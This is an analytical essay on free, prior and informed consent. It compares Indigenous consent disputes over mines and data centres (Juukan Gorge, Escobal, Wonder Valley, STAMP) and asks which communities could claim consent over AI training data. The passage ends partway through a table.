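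The Probe's *Vedanta Project in Odisha Halted Over Tribal Rights Violation Claims* reported that the central government paused the forest clearance on 30 July 2025 after evidence cast doubt on the consent. That December, a government committee still recommended first-stage clearance for 708 hectares of forest. In April 2026, villagers tried to block the building of an access road, and the clashes injured more than 60 people, about 40 of them police officers. Residents say police raided the village of Kantamal the next night and beat people, while the police say the villagers attacked first.

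In May the government gave final clearance for the road, which needs about five hectares and has a separate application from the mine, according to The Wire's *Legal challenge pending, govt clears forest diversion for Vedanta's Sijimali bauxite mine*. Mongabay India, however, describes it as clearance for the forest in general. The Reporters' Collective's *How Odisha bypassed law, helped Vedanta mine bauxite* (2026) reports that the mine itself was close to final approval.

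The Forest Rights Act applied to both hills. The clearest difference is that a judicial officer watched the votes at Niyamgiri, while villagers at Sijimali had to prove afterwards that meetings recorded in official files had never taken place. A company that buys recordings for AI training is in a similar position to the ministry reading those files, because it may receive a signed consent form for every speaker and still have no way of knowing whether the community ever met.

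### An agreement the owners could not reopen

Two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, held evidence that people had used them for 46,000 years. On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew them up to expand an iron ore mine. The destruction was legal, as CSRM's *Fixing Australia's shocking record of Indigenous heritage destruction* (2021) points out.

The traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples, had signed a land-use agreement with Rio Tinto in 2011. In 2013 a state minister permitted the company to destroy the shelters. Archaeologists excavated them in 2014 and found far more than expected, including a belt of plaited human hair, about 4,000 years old and genetically linked to PKKP people living today. The discovery did not lead to a review of the permission. Under state law, landholders could appeal against the minister's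 decision, but traditional owners could not.

Rio Tinto told a parliamentary inquiry that it had considered four designs for the pit, three of which would have spared the shelters, and that it had not presented those three to the PKKP. The design it chose gave access to more high-grade ore. Estimates of that ore's value range from $134 million, in JURIST's *Australia inquiry recommends Rio Tinto pay compensation for ‘inexcusable’ destruction* (2020), to $188 million, according to the Indigenous radio service NIRS (2021).

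When the PKKP discovered in May 2020 that Rio Tinto had already laid the explosives, their own agreement with the company restricted how they could respond. They described these restrictions at a public hearing, and the inquiry called for an end to "gag clauses", which stop Aboriginal people from speaking out against developers, as The Conversation's *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice* explains. Warren Entsch, who chaired the inquiry, said that Rio Tinto, the state and federal governments, native title law and the PKKP's own lawyers had let them down, Mining Technology reported.

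At most, the PKKP had agreed to mining in the area. They had not given informed consent to losing these shelters, which would have required knowing what was in them and that the company could mine around them. A broad data licence could cause the same problem if a community licensed its recordings for "language technology" and the developer later used them to imitate particular elders' voices.

Rio Tinto's chief executive and two other senior managers lost their jobs over the destruction. The inquiry's interim report asked the company to pay restitution and to pause work at about 1,700 other sites that it had permission to destroy, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Senate report scathing of Juukan Gorge destruction* (2020). The final report, Parliament of Australia's *A Way Forward* (2021), described Juukan Gorge as an extreme example of destruction that continues across the country.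 It recommended that traditional owners have a "right to withhold consent", according to Allam's *Juukan Gorge inquiry calls for overhaul* (2021).

Western Australia's new heritage law took full effect in July 2023, but the state repealed it that November after landowners protested. It returned to its 1972 act with amendments. Native title holders can now ask a tribunal to review a permission, and a company must tell the minister if it learns something new about a site. These changes address what went wrong at Juukan Gorge, but they do not give native title holders a right of refusal.

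### A consultation that began after the mine had opened

In 2013, Guatemala licensed the Escobal silver mine on the territory of the Xinka people. According to the Xinka Parliament (2025), the people's representative body, the government and the mine's then owner, Tahoe Resources, justified not consulting the Xinka by denying that any lived there. *Celebrating Nine Years of Peaceful Xinka Resistance* (2026), by the Peaceful Resistance of Santa Rosa, Jalapa and Jutiapa, reports that municipal referendums in the region between 2011 and 2013 produced majorities of 94 to 98 per cent against mining.

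The mine ran from 2014 until 2017, when a court suspended it. The legal challenge, filed on 17 May 2017, alleged discrimination and a violation of the Xinka people's right to consultation (Constitutional Court of Guatemala, *Expediente 4785-2017*, 2018). On 3 September 2018, Guatemala's Constitutional Court confirmed the suspension and ordered the state to consult the Xinka. Pan American Silver, a Canadian company, took over the mine in 2019.

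The consultation was extensive. Pan American Silver's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) describes a preparatory phase from May 2021 to July 2022, followed by a main phase with nine plenary sessions, 20 other meetings and five technical visits to the site. But the Xinka depended on the company for much of the information they needed. The court had required the government to pay for independent experts, but the government did not, so the Xinka raised the money themselves, according to the campaign group Earthworks (2025). Their experts reported that the company gave only limited access to key groundwater studies and supplied data in formats that were hard to use. The responsible government authorities had no copies of some of these studies.

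Even when both sides had the same figures, they disagreed about what the figures meant. The company's studies found that vibrations from blasting met US standards and only just exceeded German ones. The Xinka's experts replied that these standards did not suit local houses, many of which have adobe or rammed-earth walls, and concluded that blasting had very probably caused some of the cracks. They also found that the company had no water measurements from before exploration began. The Xinka Parliament cites a health ministry finding of arsenic above the permitted limit in local water, while Pan American Silver cites evidence from ministries that the mine is not linked to the arsenic. Both could be right, since rock can release arsenic naturally. Measurements from before the mine might have settled the question, and the Xinka could have demanded them if the consultation had happened earlier.

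This problem would also arise with AI. A hospital that consults its nurses two years after introducing scheduling software may have no record of how they worked without it.

On 8 May 2025 the Xinka Parliament answered that "the Xinka people do not consent to the mining project". Its reasons included damage to water, homes and sacred places, and the state's inability to supervise the mine. In its account of the same month, Pan American Silver says instead that the parliament submitted a document "outlining their concerns and conclusions", which the government is now discussing. The company also says it has offered to invest in drinking water and to give the parliament a role in the project.

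The refusal is clear, but it has not settled the dispute. In June 2026 the resistance movement announced that the results had gone to the central government, and it demanded the mine's permanent closure before the general elections. Pan American Silver has no date for reopening the mine. A year after the decision, the company still had not publicly recognised it, according to Earthworks' *One year later, we’re still waiting for Pan American Silver* (2026). The company has good reason to wait, because the reserves contain about 264 million ounces of silver, according to *Indigenous group says ‘no’ to Pan American’s Escobal mine in Guatemala*.

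So far the court's suspension has kept the mine shut, since it began eight years before the Xinka gave their answer. The suspension also means that delay costs the company money. If the mine had kept running during the talks, the company would have had little reason to finish them.

The Xinka also faced pressure while they decided. The company brought more than 3,700 visitors to the mine in 2025 and paid for medical visits and training courses nearby. It presents this as openness and support for the community, but Xinka leaders say the visits and publicity spread misinformation. Earthworks' *Consultation advances with Xinka Indigenous people on Pan American Silver's mine* reports that the Xinka leader Noé Gómez Barrera was killed during the process.

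### Peru, where most consultations end in agreement

In June 2009, clashes near the town of Bagua, Peru, over government decrees on Amazonian land killed 33 people, 23 of them police officers. Two years later Peru adopted a prior consultation law, which requires the state to consult Indigenous peoples about any measure that could directly affect their collective rights. An agreement binds both sides, but if they do not agree, the state decides. The regulations allow at most 120 days from the publication of the proposal to the end of the dialogue.

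The ministry has usually consulted communities about a mine shortly before it authorises work to start. By then the company already holds a concession and often has an approved environmental study, so the community is commenting on a finished design. For oil, the state consults before it signs the contract for a block. This is early enough to change the decision, but nobody has yet studied what drilling there would do. Unless the state consults again once the environmental study exists, the community will have given its view without knowing the likely effects.

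Most consultations on mining and oil under this law have ended in agreement. Officials can reasonably point out that many communities want jobs, roads and clinics, and that a formal dialogue gives them a chance to ask for these. But a community that expects the state to approve the project anyway has little to gain by refusing, because it would get the mine and lose the chance to negotiate conditions. In *Unfulfilled Promises of the Consultation Approach* (2016), a study of oil and gas consultations in Bolivia and Peru, Riccarda Flemmer and Almut Schilling-Vacaflor identified unequal power as one of the main obstacles to effective participation.

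The share of consultations that end in agreement is therefore a poor measure of consent, because a procedure in which nobody could refuse would score 100 per cent. Any such figures that AI companies publish would be more informative if they included how many proposals communities had rejected and what happened to those proposals.

### Who signed in the Philippines

Philippine law is stronger than Peru's on paper. Under the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997, no government agency may license a project on ancestral land until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples certifies that the community has consented. The act defines consent as a consensus of all members under their own customary law, free from outside manipulation. A company that needs this certificate has a strong interest in who speaks for the community.

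On Mount Canatuan, in the south of the country, the commission recognised a council of elders, which consented to a gold mine run by a subsidiary of the Canadian company TVI Pacific. Traditional leaders of the Subanon, who hold the mountain sacred, objected that the council was not one of their institutions and that some of its members had no customary authority there. A Subanon customary court found against the company, and the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination took up the case. In 2011, after years of mining there, the company took part in a cleansing ritual to atone for what it had done to the mountain.

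The certificate made this problem harder to correct. Without it, an official might have asked whether the Subanon agreed. Once the commission issued it, the company could present it as proof that they had agreed, and the people who objected had to show that the government had recognised the wrong leaders.

### How common conflict is, and what it costs

Well-known disputes like these tend to be the ones that went badly. Larger studies show how far such harms extend, although they have a similar bias.

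In *Global Impacts of Extractive and Industrial Development Projects on Indigenous Peoples' Lifeways, Lands, and Rights* (2023), Arnim Scheidel, Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues analysed 3,081 conflicts from the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database to which researchers and activists contribute cases. The projects affected Indigenous peoples in at least 34 per cent of the conflicts, more than five times their share of the world's population. Mining, fossil fuels, dams, and farming, forestry and fishing accounted for more than three quarters of those cases. Contributors reported damage to the landscape in 56 per cent of them, lost livelihoods in 52 per cent and dispossession of land in 50 per cent.

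The atlas records only conflicts, so a mine that opened with everyone's agreement would not appear in it. The study therefore cannot show that half of all projects on Indigenous land dispossess people, or that projects with a consent procedure do better than those without one. The atlas also depends on who contributes, and it probably misses many disputes in remote places or in countries where reporting them is dangerous, which would make the total too low. The study is good evidence that these harms are widespread, but it is not good evidence of how often consent procedures fail.

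In *Conflict Translates Environmental and Social Risk into Business Costs* (2014), Daniel Franks, Rachel Davis and colleagues studied what conflict with communities costs companies. They interviewed finance, legal and sustainability professionals in mining, oil and gas, and examined 50 projects around the world. A mine that costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build could lose roughly $20 million for each week of delayed production, measured as the present value of the lost income. Companies often failed to count the full cost of conflict, including the time senior managers spent on it.

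The $20 million figure applies to very large mines and is based on reports from people in the industry, so multiplying it by the length of any given dispute would give a misleading estimate of the losses. The researchers did not test whether obtaining consent would have avoided those losses. They do show that a community that can delay a mine has bargaining power, even if the law gives it no veto.

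### Failures that recur, and their equivalents in AI

The cases differ in law, country and outcome, but five failures keep appearing.

- Asking late. Guatemala consulted the Xinka years after the mine opened. An AI developer can do the same by copying public recordings first and asking for permission once the model works. Stopping a model's use during the talks, as the court stopped the mine, would give the developer a reason to conclude them.
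- Letting the company control the information. Rio Tinto knew about the other pit designs and the PKKP did not. AI developers also know much more than the communities they approach, but there is an additional difficulty. A mining company usually knows what it intends to dig up, whereas a developer may not know what its next model will be able to do with the same data.
- Choosing convenient representatives. A company that wants to mine usually has to show that some local body agreed, even if it is the wrong one. For data, a developer may need no council at all, only a few willing speakers.
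- Giving people no way to withdraw or reopen their consent. The PKKP could not reconsider when the excavation changed what they knew. An AI contract could allow this for future uses, although it is much harder to undo training that has already taken place.
- Leaving a refusal without enforcement. The villages at Sijimali voted no and the clearances continued, even though a mine needs permits. Training a model often needs none.

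Better paperwork would not correct most of these failures. At Sijimali and Mount Canatuan, the paperwork existed and was part of the problem. An independent witness, money for the community's own experts and a body that can stop the project would do more, but each requires somebody to spend money or give up control.

### Whether a good process prevents conflict

Supporters of FPIC in business often reply that consent pays for itself. A company that listens early can move a road or a pit while it is still cheap to do so, and people who helped set the terms have less reason to obstruct the project. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, made this argument in *Development Without Conflict* (2007). Its most favourable example was Malampaya, a gas project in the Philippines led by Shell. The institute estimated that working with the communities cost about $6 million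 and saved $50 million to $72 million by avoiding delays.

The mechanism is plausible, and the Franks study makes savings on this scale believable. But the evidence that good procedures reduce conflict is weak. The Malampaya estimate depends on guessing how long the delays would otherwise have lasted, and one success does not show what usually happens. Companies may also run their best consultations where people already favour the project, so the consultation might have little to do with the lack of conflict. A convincing study would compare similar projects with and without a real power of refusal, including little-known ones, but none of the studies described here does this.

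A project can also go ahead peacefully without people wanting it. They may keep quiet because they are afraid or believe that objecting is useless. Peru's agreements might reflect satisfaction in one community and resignation in another. At Niyamgiri, a well-supervised process ended in a clear refusal. The company lost, but the consent process had worked. Companies that judge free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) only by whether it prevents delays will count that result as a failure.

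The business argument for seeking consent is weaker still for AI training. Conflict is expensive for mining companies because people can occupy a road, and every week of delay costs money. A community cannot physically stop a developer from copying its stories, and if it refuses to sell new recordings, the developer can often find others. Bad publicity and lawsuits may cost the developer something, but a small language community would struggle to make them as expensive as a closed mine. Developers that seek consent only when it saves money will therefore have less reason to seek it than mining companies do, unless a law or a contract makes it expensive to ignore a refusal.

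## Consent to data centres on Indigenous land

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) already covers data centres on Indigenous land, as it covers mines. Disputes have mostly been about whether a government consulted anyone, and few have reached the question of consent. In the best-documented dispute, in Alberta, a First Nation has spent more than a year and a half trying to get a ruling on whether the province should have consulted it.

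### Wonder Valley

O'Leary Digital, a company backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary, wants to build Wonder Valley, a C$70 billion data-centre campus, about 40 kilometres south of Grande Prairie. Its capacity would be 7.5 gigawatts according to Weisberg (2026), *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*, or nine according to MacPherson (2026), *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews*. Even the lower figure is 75 times the capacity of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, which Mongabay reports can use as much electricity as 100,000 households.

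The site is in an industrial park on land that Alberta has been transferring to the Municipal District of Greenview, the local government. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has about 4,000 members and a reserve in the region. Its members hunt, fish and trap across a much wider area under Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement with the Crown, and they rely on the Smoky River for drinking water.

The dispute began over that river. On 10 February 2025 Greenview applied for a licence to take 6 million cubic metres of water a year from it for the early development of Wonder Valley, and Alberta granted the licence on 7 April. The province's Aboriginal Consultation Office had already decided, in November 2024, that nobody needed to consult the Nation. According to the Nation's account in the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board's *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026), the office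 took six days to decide that the effect on treaty rights would be negligible, and did not ask the Nation for its views.

Four days after Greenview applied, the minister for Indigenous relations told the Nation that nobody had submitted an application, according to Walker (2026), in *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front*. The Nation learned otherwise on 9 April, when it asked for a different document at a meeting with ministers and received a copy of the licence.

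The Nation appealed to the Environmental Appeals Board, which dismissed the case in April 2026. The board accepted that the Nation's members use the river but found no evidence that this licence would directly harm them. The Nation said it had no technical evidence because nobody had consulted it, and the board replied that the Nation had had more than seven months to gather some. However, the Nation received the government's records only about three weeks before it filed its first submission.

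The board had good grounds on the volume of water. The licence covers about 0.06 per cent of the river's annual flow, and its conditions reduce or stop pumping when the river runs low. Greenview eventually wants four times as much water for the whole park, which would still be about 0.2 per cent. But the Nation also objects to the cumulative effect of industry on the area, and it says nobody consulted it, an issue the board had no power to rule on.

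A court does have that power. In October 2025 the Nation asked Alberta's Court of King's Bench to review the licence, naming the province and Greenview as respondents. O'Leary Digital applied to strike out the case that December. According to Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues*, the company argued that it was the real beneficiary of the licence, because it had agreed to buy the licence and some of the land from Greenview, and that the Nation had failed to serve it with the court papers in time.

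Justice P.K. Johal rejected this on 13 August 2026. O'Leary Digital had given the court a 59-page agreement with only five readable pages, so the judge could not tell whether the company's rights had taken effect. When the Nation sued, it did not know that O'Leary Digital existed, because the project's representatives had used other company names. "ODL [O'Leary Digital] cannot withhold basic information and then blame SLCN [the Nation]," Johal wrote. The company has appealed.

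The ruling allowed the case to continue but decided nothing about consultation, and the licence remains valid. The Nation has since challenged two more decisions by Alberta: exempting Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment, and choosing the "lowest possible level" of consultation, which gave the Nation 15 working days to respond to the plans. The court is due to hear the licence case in December 2026. Even if the Nation wins, it will probably get a proper consultation rather than a right to refuse, given how Canadian courts interpret the duty to consult.

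### A data centre beside a reservation

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory in western New York borders a 1,250-acre industrial park called STAMP. In 2025 the county's economic development agency authorised nearly $472 million in public subsidies for a $6.3 billion data centre that the Texas company Stream planned to build there. The Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued in July, alleging that the agency had ended its environmental review without details of the project, according to Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025).

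Central Current's *What Haudenosaunee resistance to reindustrialization means for ancestral lands* recounts that Stream dropped the plan that November. In late December, Stream applied to build a 2.2-million-square-foot complex that would draw 500 megawatts. The building it first proposed would have covered 900,000 square feet. *Update on STAMP Data Center* (Ciurczak, Sierra Club, 2026) adds that Stream asked for $801 million in tax incentives and promised 125 permanent jobs, or about $6.4 million per job. The UN guidance on FPIC allows a company to return after a refusal with a proposal that meets the people's objections, but Stream's new proposal was more than twice the size of the first.

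In July 2026, on the eve of a state moratorium on data centres, the landowner, Plug Power, announced that it would sell the land to Stream for $142 million, with a final deadline of March to complete the deal (Ashley (2026), in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). In November, the Nation's supporters were still asking the governor to stop the project. They rely on the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, which promises the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy that includes the Seneca, the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands, according to the Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026).

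The Nation has a functioning government, and its Council of Chiefs has long opposed industry at STAMP. But the site is just outside the reservation, so the chiefs have had to rely on state environmental law and a treaty argument. Indigenous governments can do more inside their own jurisdictions. Mongabay reports that the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have all passed moratoriums on data centres. Rickert (2026) reports in *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* that the Saint Regis Mohawk council formally opposed large data centres on and near its territory in October 2026. The council has much less power over nearby land than over its own territory.

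A data centre built near a reservation can affect it through shared rivers and power lines. Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples would cover such a project, but the declaration does not bind the United States.

### Many permits and no single decision

Governments rarely approve a data centre in one decision. One office may transfer the land, another may license the water, and others may deal with the power supply, air pollution and sewage. An Indigenous people may therefore have no single point at which to consent to the project or refuse it.

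When Alberta consulted Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation about transferring the land in 2020 and 2021, the Nation raised 57 concerns about water. The Nation says officials answered that they would consider environmental concerns about water later, when they received applications for specific projects. When Greenview applied for a water licence, the consultation office found the amount of water too small to require consultation. Greenview argued before the appeals board that the harms the Nation described came from the industrial park as a whole and not from this licence. An environmental impact assessment could have examined the whole project, but the province considers such assessments unnecessary for data centres.

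This also happens in the United States. STAMP needs a 9.5-mile wastewater pipeline, part of which would run through a national wildlife refuge. A federal agency approved that part separately, and the Tonawanda Seneca had to challenge it in a separate lawsuit (Earthjustice's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation Files Lawsuit Challenging Industrial Sewage Pipeline*).

In New Mexico, officials were considering water and air permits for Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus, in separate proceedings while construction was well underway. The state's Supreme Court paused both proceedings in August 2026, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *New Mexico Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter permitting processes*. Ironcloud (2026), in *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers*, accuses the developer of avoiding tribal consultation, but environmental groups won the pause by alleging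 a lack of due process.

One solution is to require consent for the whole project before a government commits any public land or water to it, and to make every later permit depend on that consent. The Inter-American Court's safeguards in *Saramaka* already apply to a development plan, which is broader than a single permit. But the developer may not yet know at that point how much water it needs or who will rent the computers, so the people would have to consent again once the design exists, as with oil blocks in Peru.

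First Nations in Alberta are also challenging the province's consultation system as a whole. The province argued that they could contest consultation only one project at a time. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2025 and let the case go to trial, according to Mondaq's *Alberta Court of Appeal confirms that systemic challenge to provincial consultation regime*. Such a trial could examine the combined effect of many small decisions.

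### Non-disclosure agreements

Data-centre developers often ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling them who the customer is or how much power and water the site will use. Officials who sign cannot tell residents, who may first hear of the project when the land deal is nearly complete. In *Demanding better conversations about data centers* (2026), the Indigenous journalist Mark Trahant argues that no elected official should ever sign such an agreement.

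Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. If landowners learn that a large technology company is looking for a site, they will raise their prices, and competitors can learn a lot from a company's electricity plans. These reasons justify keeping a search quiet for a few months. They are much weaker once a developer has chosen a site and wants a permit, because a people cannot give informed consent without knowing the water demand, the power source and the company responsible.

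Showing the plans to a nation's leaders in confidence does not solve the problem, because a council that has promised secrecy cannot explain to its members what they are deciding. Members may also come to suspect the council. Unlike the gag clauses at Juukan Gorge, which silenced the traditional owners after they had signed, a non-disclosure agreement can keep a community from learning what it is agreeing to. A confidentiality agreement could instead cover only prices and security details, and expire before any vote or public decision.

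Ordinary commercial confidentiality can have a similar effect, as it did at Wonder Valley. Greenview's chief administrator told Walker that the hidden pages of the purchase agreement contained legally protected commercial and financial information, and that Greenview might release more later. That may be true of the price, but the agreement also concerns who will control the water, which the Nation needs to know now.

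Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation in New Zealand, has prepared material for tribal leaders on the effects of large data centres and what to consider before signing an agreement. The material helps leaders ask better questions, but they still depend on the developer for answers.

### A nation that owns the majority

Some Indigenous nations want data centres. Mongabay reports that the Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta has announced plans for a 650-megawatt data centre, which will get its electricity from an idle power plant, and has a 51 per cent stake in the project.

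A majority stake can give a nation a share of the profits and a vote on decisions long after the permits are issued, which a consultation cannot. It also exposes the nation to losses if customers leave. The amount of control that comes with 51 per cent depends on other terms, including who lends the money, who runs the site and which decisions need the minority owner's agreement. A stake does not prove that members consented, since a council can sign an investment deal without asking them. Woodland Cree also cannot consent for other nations that use the same land or water.

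Ownership makes a nation's consent more meaningful, because the nation helps to set the terms. Trahant thinks it is fine for tribes to pause or refuse data centres, but he would also like them to discuss what they need from data storage and AI.

### What advocates asked for in Geneva

At the UN Expert Mechanism's meeting in July 2026, Indigenous leaders called for data-centre projects to comply with the principle of free, prior and informed consent. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that large data centres were already putting pressure on Sámi territories, and that the Sámi needed to take part in discussions about priorities and limits. Rochelle Diver of the International Indian Treaty Council asked for support for a moratorium. Matthew Rantanen, a Cree advocate for internet access, told Mongabay that permits should require detailed studies of the available resources,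 and that affected people should be involved throughout a project's life.

A requirement for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) would let Woodland Cree go ahead with its project, while a general moratorium would stop it along with the projects that other nations oppose. A temporary pause is easier to defend where a government has no working consent procedure, because developers would otherwise build the data centres before one exists.

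Aluki Kotierk, the Inuk chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, told the meeting that the energy, water and minerals for data centres often come from Indigenous lands without meaningful participation or consent. *Energy Transition Minerals and Their Intersection with Land-Connected Peoples* (Owen, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,097 mining projects and found that 54 per cent were on or near Indigenous peoples' land. The study covered minerals for clean energy, not for AI. Data centres also use copper and lithium, but most of this metal goes to other uses. FPIC applies at the mine, but a company that buys finished servers may not know which mines the metal in them came from.

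### What consent to a site leaves out

Consent to a data centre covers the building and its effects on the surrounding land, water and air, but not what its computers are used for. Even if Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation agreed to every detail of the Wonder Valley data centre, a customer could use it to train a model on recordings of Cree speakers without asking them. If the Nation refused the project, the customer could train the same model at a data centre elsewhere, such as in Texas.

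A nation that owns the land or most of the company could put restrictions in the lease, such as a ban on police surveillance systems. The restrictions would be hard to enforce, because operators often cannot see what their customers run, and a customer who dislikes a restriction can move the work elsewhere.

A right tied to the site also excludes people whom a data centre harms from far away. Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, told the Geneva meeting that her homeland has no data centres, but that their energy use adds to the warming that is melting its ice. Permits for data centres in Alberta or New York would not require anyone to ask her.

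## Which communities can claim a right of consent, and who speaks for them

A right of consent tied to a building site does not protect people who live far from the site but are still harmed by AI. A wider right would require deciding which groups hold it and who may speak for them. Indigenous peoples have several reasons for claiming free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), some of which also apply to Welsh speakers, illustrators or nurses. But few such groups have anyone who could consent for all their members.

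### Four reasons for Indigenous consent

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) three aims: to restore Indigenous peoples' control over their land and resources, to restore their cultural integrity, and to correct the power imbalance between them and states.

- Self-determination. International law gives peoples the right to decide their own future. The right grew out of decolonisation, and the Expert Mechanism takes it to include the freedom to accept or refuse projects that affect a people.
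- Title to territory. A people that owns land can decide who uses it, as other owners can.
- Cultural survival. Some projects would destroy the way of life that makes a people distinct.
- Past dispossession. Governments took Indigenous land on the theory that its inhabitants were too inferior to own it. Requiring their consent is partly a remedy for that.

These reasons justify different powers. A people with self-determination or title may refuse a harmless project simply because they dislike it. Cultural survival supports a refusal only when the project threatens serious damage. Past dispossession explains why a people should not have to trust the state to weigh their interests fairly.

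### Which reasons hold for other groups

Speakers of a minority language come closest to the Indigenous case. Schools in Wales and Brittany once punished children for speaking Welsh or Breton, and a language can die out if its speakers stop passing it on. Some of these groups can therefore base a claim on cultural survival and past mistreatment. Only groups that are peoples, as many Catalans and Kurds say they are, can invoke self-determination. None can base a claim on title to their language, because nobody owns a language.

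Artists' best argument for a right of consent is that they own their work. An illustrator usually owns the copyright in her drawings as an individual, so other illustrators have no obvious right to stop her from licensing them for training. Illustrators do share an interest in their fees, which copyright doesn't protect. A model that imitates a style can lower everyone's fees, including those of illustrators whose work the developer never copied. This interest is more like that of workers in a shrinking trade than that of a people losing its culture.

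Patients already have a strong individual right to refuse, which comes from control over their own bodies. Some also belong to groups that doctors have abused. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld syphilis treatment from hundreds of Black men. But patients with a disease need research into it, so a collective refusal could harm the patients it was meant to protect.

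Residents of a heavily policed district and workers under an automated manager have a different claim, based on the power others have over them. People who must live under a rule should have a say in it, a democratic argument that supports a vote or representation more easily than a veto. The argument is stronger for workers in one respect, because they rarely elect their employer, while residents can vote for the city council. Where police have a record of racial discrimination, residents also have a claim based on past wrongs.

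People whom an algorithm has grouped together, for example as likely to miss a loan payment, have none of the four reasons. They share no territory, culture or history as a group, though the grouping may still harm them.

### Whether extending consent would weaken it

The argument for extending the right of consent beyond Indigenous peoples is that communities treated in similar ways should have similar protection. A developer who copies Sámi and Welsh recordings does the same thing to both communities, and both may then hear poor imitations of their language. International law also offers a precedent, since the Inter-American Court extended Indigenous peoples' protection to the Saramaka.

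Barume's point that FPIC is a remedy for a particular wrong is one argument against extending it to other groups. Another is that a right shared with everyone may come to mean very little. If illustrators, patients and hospital staff all held "FPIC", governments would need a version that worked for all of them, which would probably be consultation. Officials could then offer Indigenous peoples consultation instead of consent.

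Extending the right of consent could also let a majority outvote an Indigenous people. Many people who speak or study Māori are not Māori. If everyone who uses the language counted as the affected community, learners who want a better translation app could approve a use that the tribes oppose.

The two sides would disagree less if the rights had different names and legal bases. An Indigenous people's consent would rest on self-determination, and other groups could not override it. Workers could get a right of consent from labour law, and city residents from a local ordinance. These rights might be narrower and easier to repeal, but they would not require classifying a nurses' union as a people. Minority-language speakers are hard to place under this arrangement because some have nearly the same reasons for claiming a right of consent as Indigenous peoples, but a much weaker legal position.

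### Whether obeying the law is already consent

A more basic objection to new consent rights is that most communities have already consented through their governments. Steel (2026) makes this argument about medical trials in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, but it also applies to AI.

Steel begins with people who do not take part in a trial but may be harmed by it. If each of them could veto the trial, almost no research could happen, since even a safe trial makes it harder to park near the clinic. Individual vetoes can also conflict. Suppose driving slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that your floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If both people can veto the risk to themselves, you are not allowed to do either.

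The right to decide must therefore belong to the community as a whole. But Steel argues that a democratic community already exercises that right by making laws, and that a researcher who follows those laws has the community's permission.

Smaller groups are no better placed to decide, because it is hard to say who counts as affected. A French trial gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial could have changed infection rates and sexual norms among gay men who did not take part, which seems to be a reason to ask gay men generally. But any resulting antibiotic resistance could spread to anyone who is sexually active, so the same reasoning would include them too. The political philosopher Robert Goodin similarly argued in 2007 that giving a vote to everyone whom a decision might affect would let nearly everyone vote on nearly everything.

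Steel accepts that some governments cannot speak for groups they exclude or persecute, but wants to keep this exception narrow. Every country has marginalised groups, and if that alone cancelled a government's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over taxes and traffic. Even where a government lacks this authority, research may sometimes go ahead without consent, just as doctors may treat an unconscious patient who has no relatives. Steel's example is a study that hardly anyone would oppose, of reflective roof coatings that keep homes cooler.

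This is a good argument for letting an elected city council decide about police cameras, provided that residents hear of the plan and the council actually votes on it. It works less well for training data. A company in California that copies Welsh recordings is subject to American law, which Welsh speakers had no part in making. For an Indigenous people, the argument depends on the state's right to speak for them, which is in dispute.

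Steel also accepts that a legislature can require researchers to ask a community directly, and says this may sometimes be an excellent idea. On this view, a community has a right of consent only once a legislature creates it. Until then, a developer who obeys the law has no further duty to ask the community for permission.

### Matching protections to how a community is organised

In *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (*Science*, 2000), the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a way to decide which communities researchers should ask. They listed features a community may have, such as a common culture, a shared economy, means of communication and a legitimate political authority, and protections ranging from advice on a study's design to consent before publication. For each protection, they asked which features a community needs to use it.

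Only a legitimate political authority can consent on a community's behalf. A tribe or a town may have such an authority. An association of people with HIV can represent its members' views but cannot bind everyone with the virus, so researchers should consult it rather than seek its consent. A group with neither an authority nor representatives is protected only by its members' individual consent.

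Guidance on cluster trials, which assign whole villages, clinics or schools to different treatments, follows the same logic. *The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer et al.) says researchers need a gatekeeper's permission when a trial may substantially affect a group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to decide on the group's behalf. The gatekeeper cannot consent for individual members, and *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* also says that community consent does not replace individual consent.

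Getting both collective and individual consent for AI training would mean asking a community's council and also an elder who records her stories. For cameras on a public street, individual consent is impractical, so a collective decision may be the only consent available.

Applied to AI, the scheme gives roughly these results:

| Group | Who could speak for it | Suitable protection | Main difficulty |
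|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous people with its own government | Its council, assembly or chiefs | Community consent, as well as consent from each contributor | Outsiders may approach the wrong institution |
| Minority-language speakers | An elected regional government in some places, associations in others | Consent where a legitimate government represents them, otherwise consultation | Many speakers live elsewhere |
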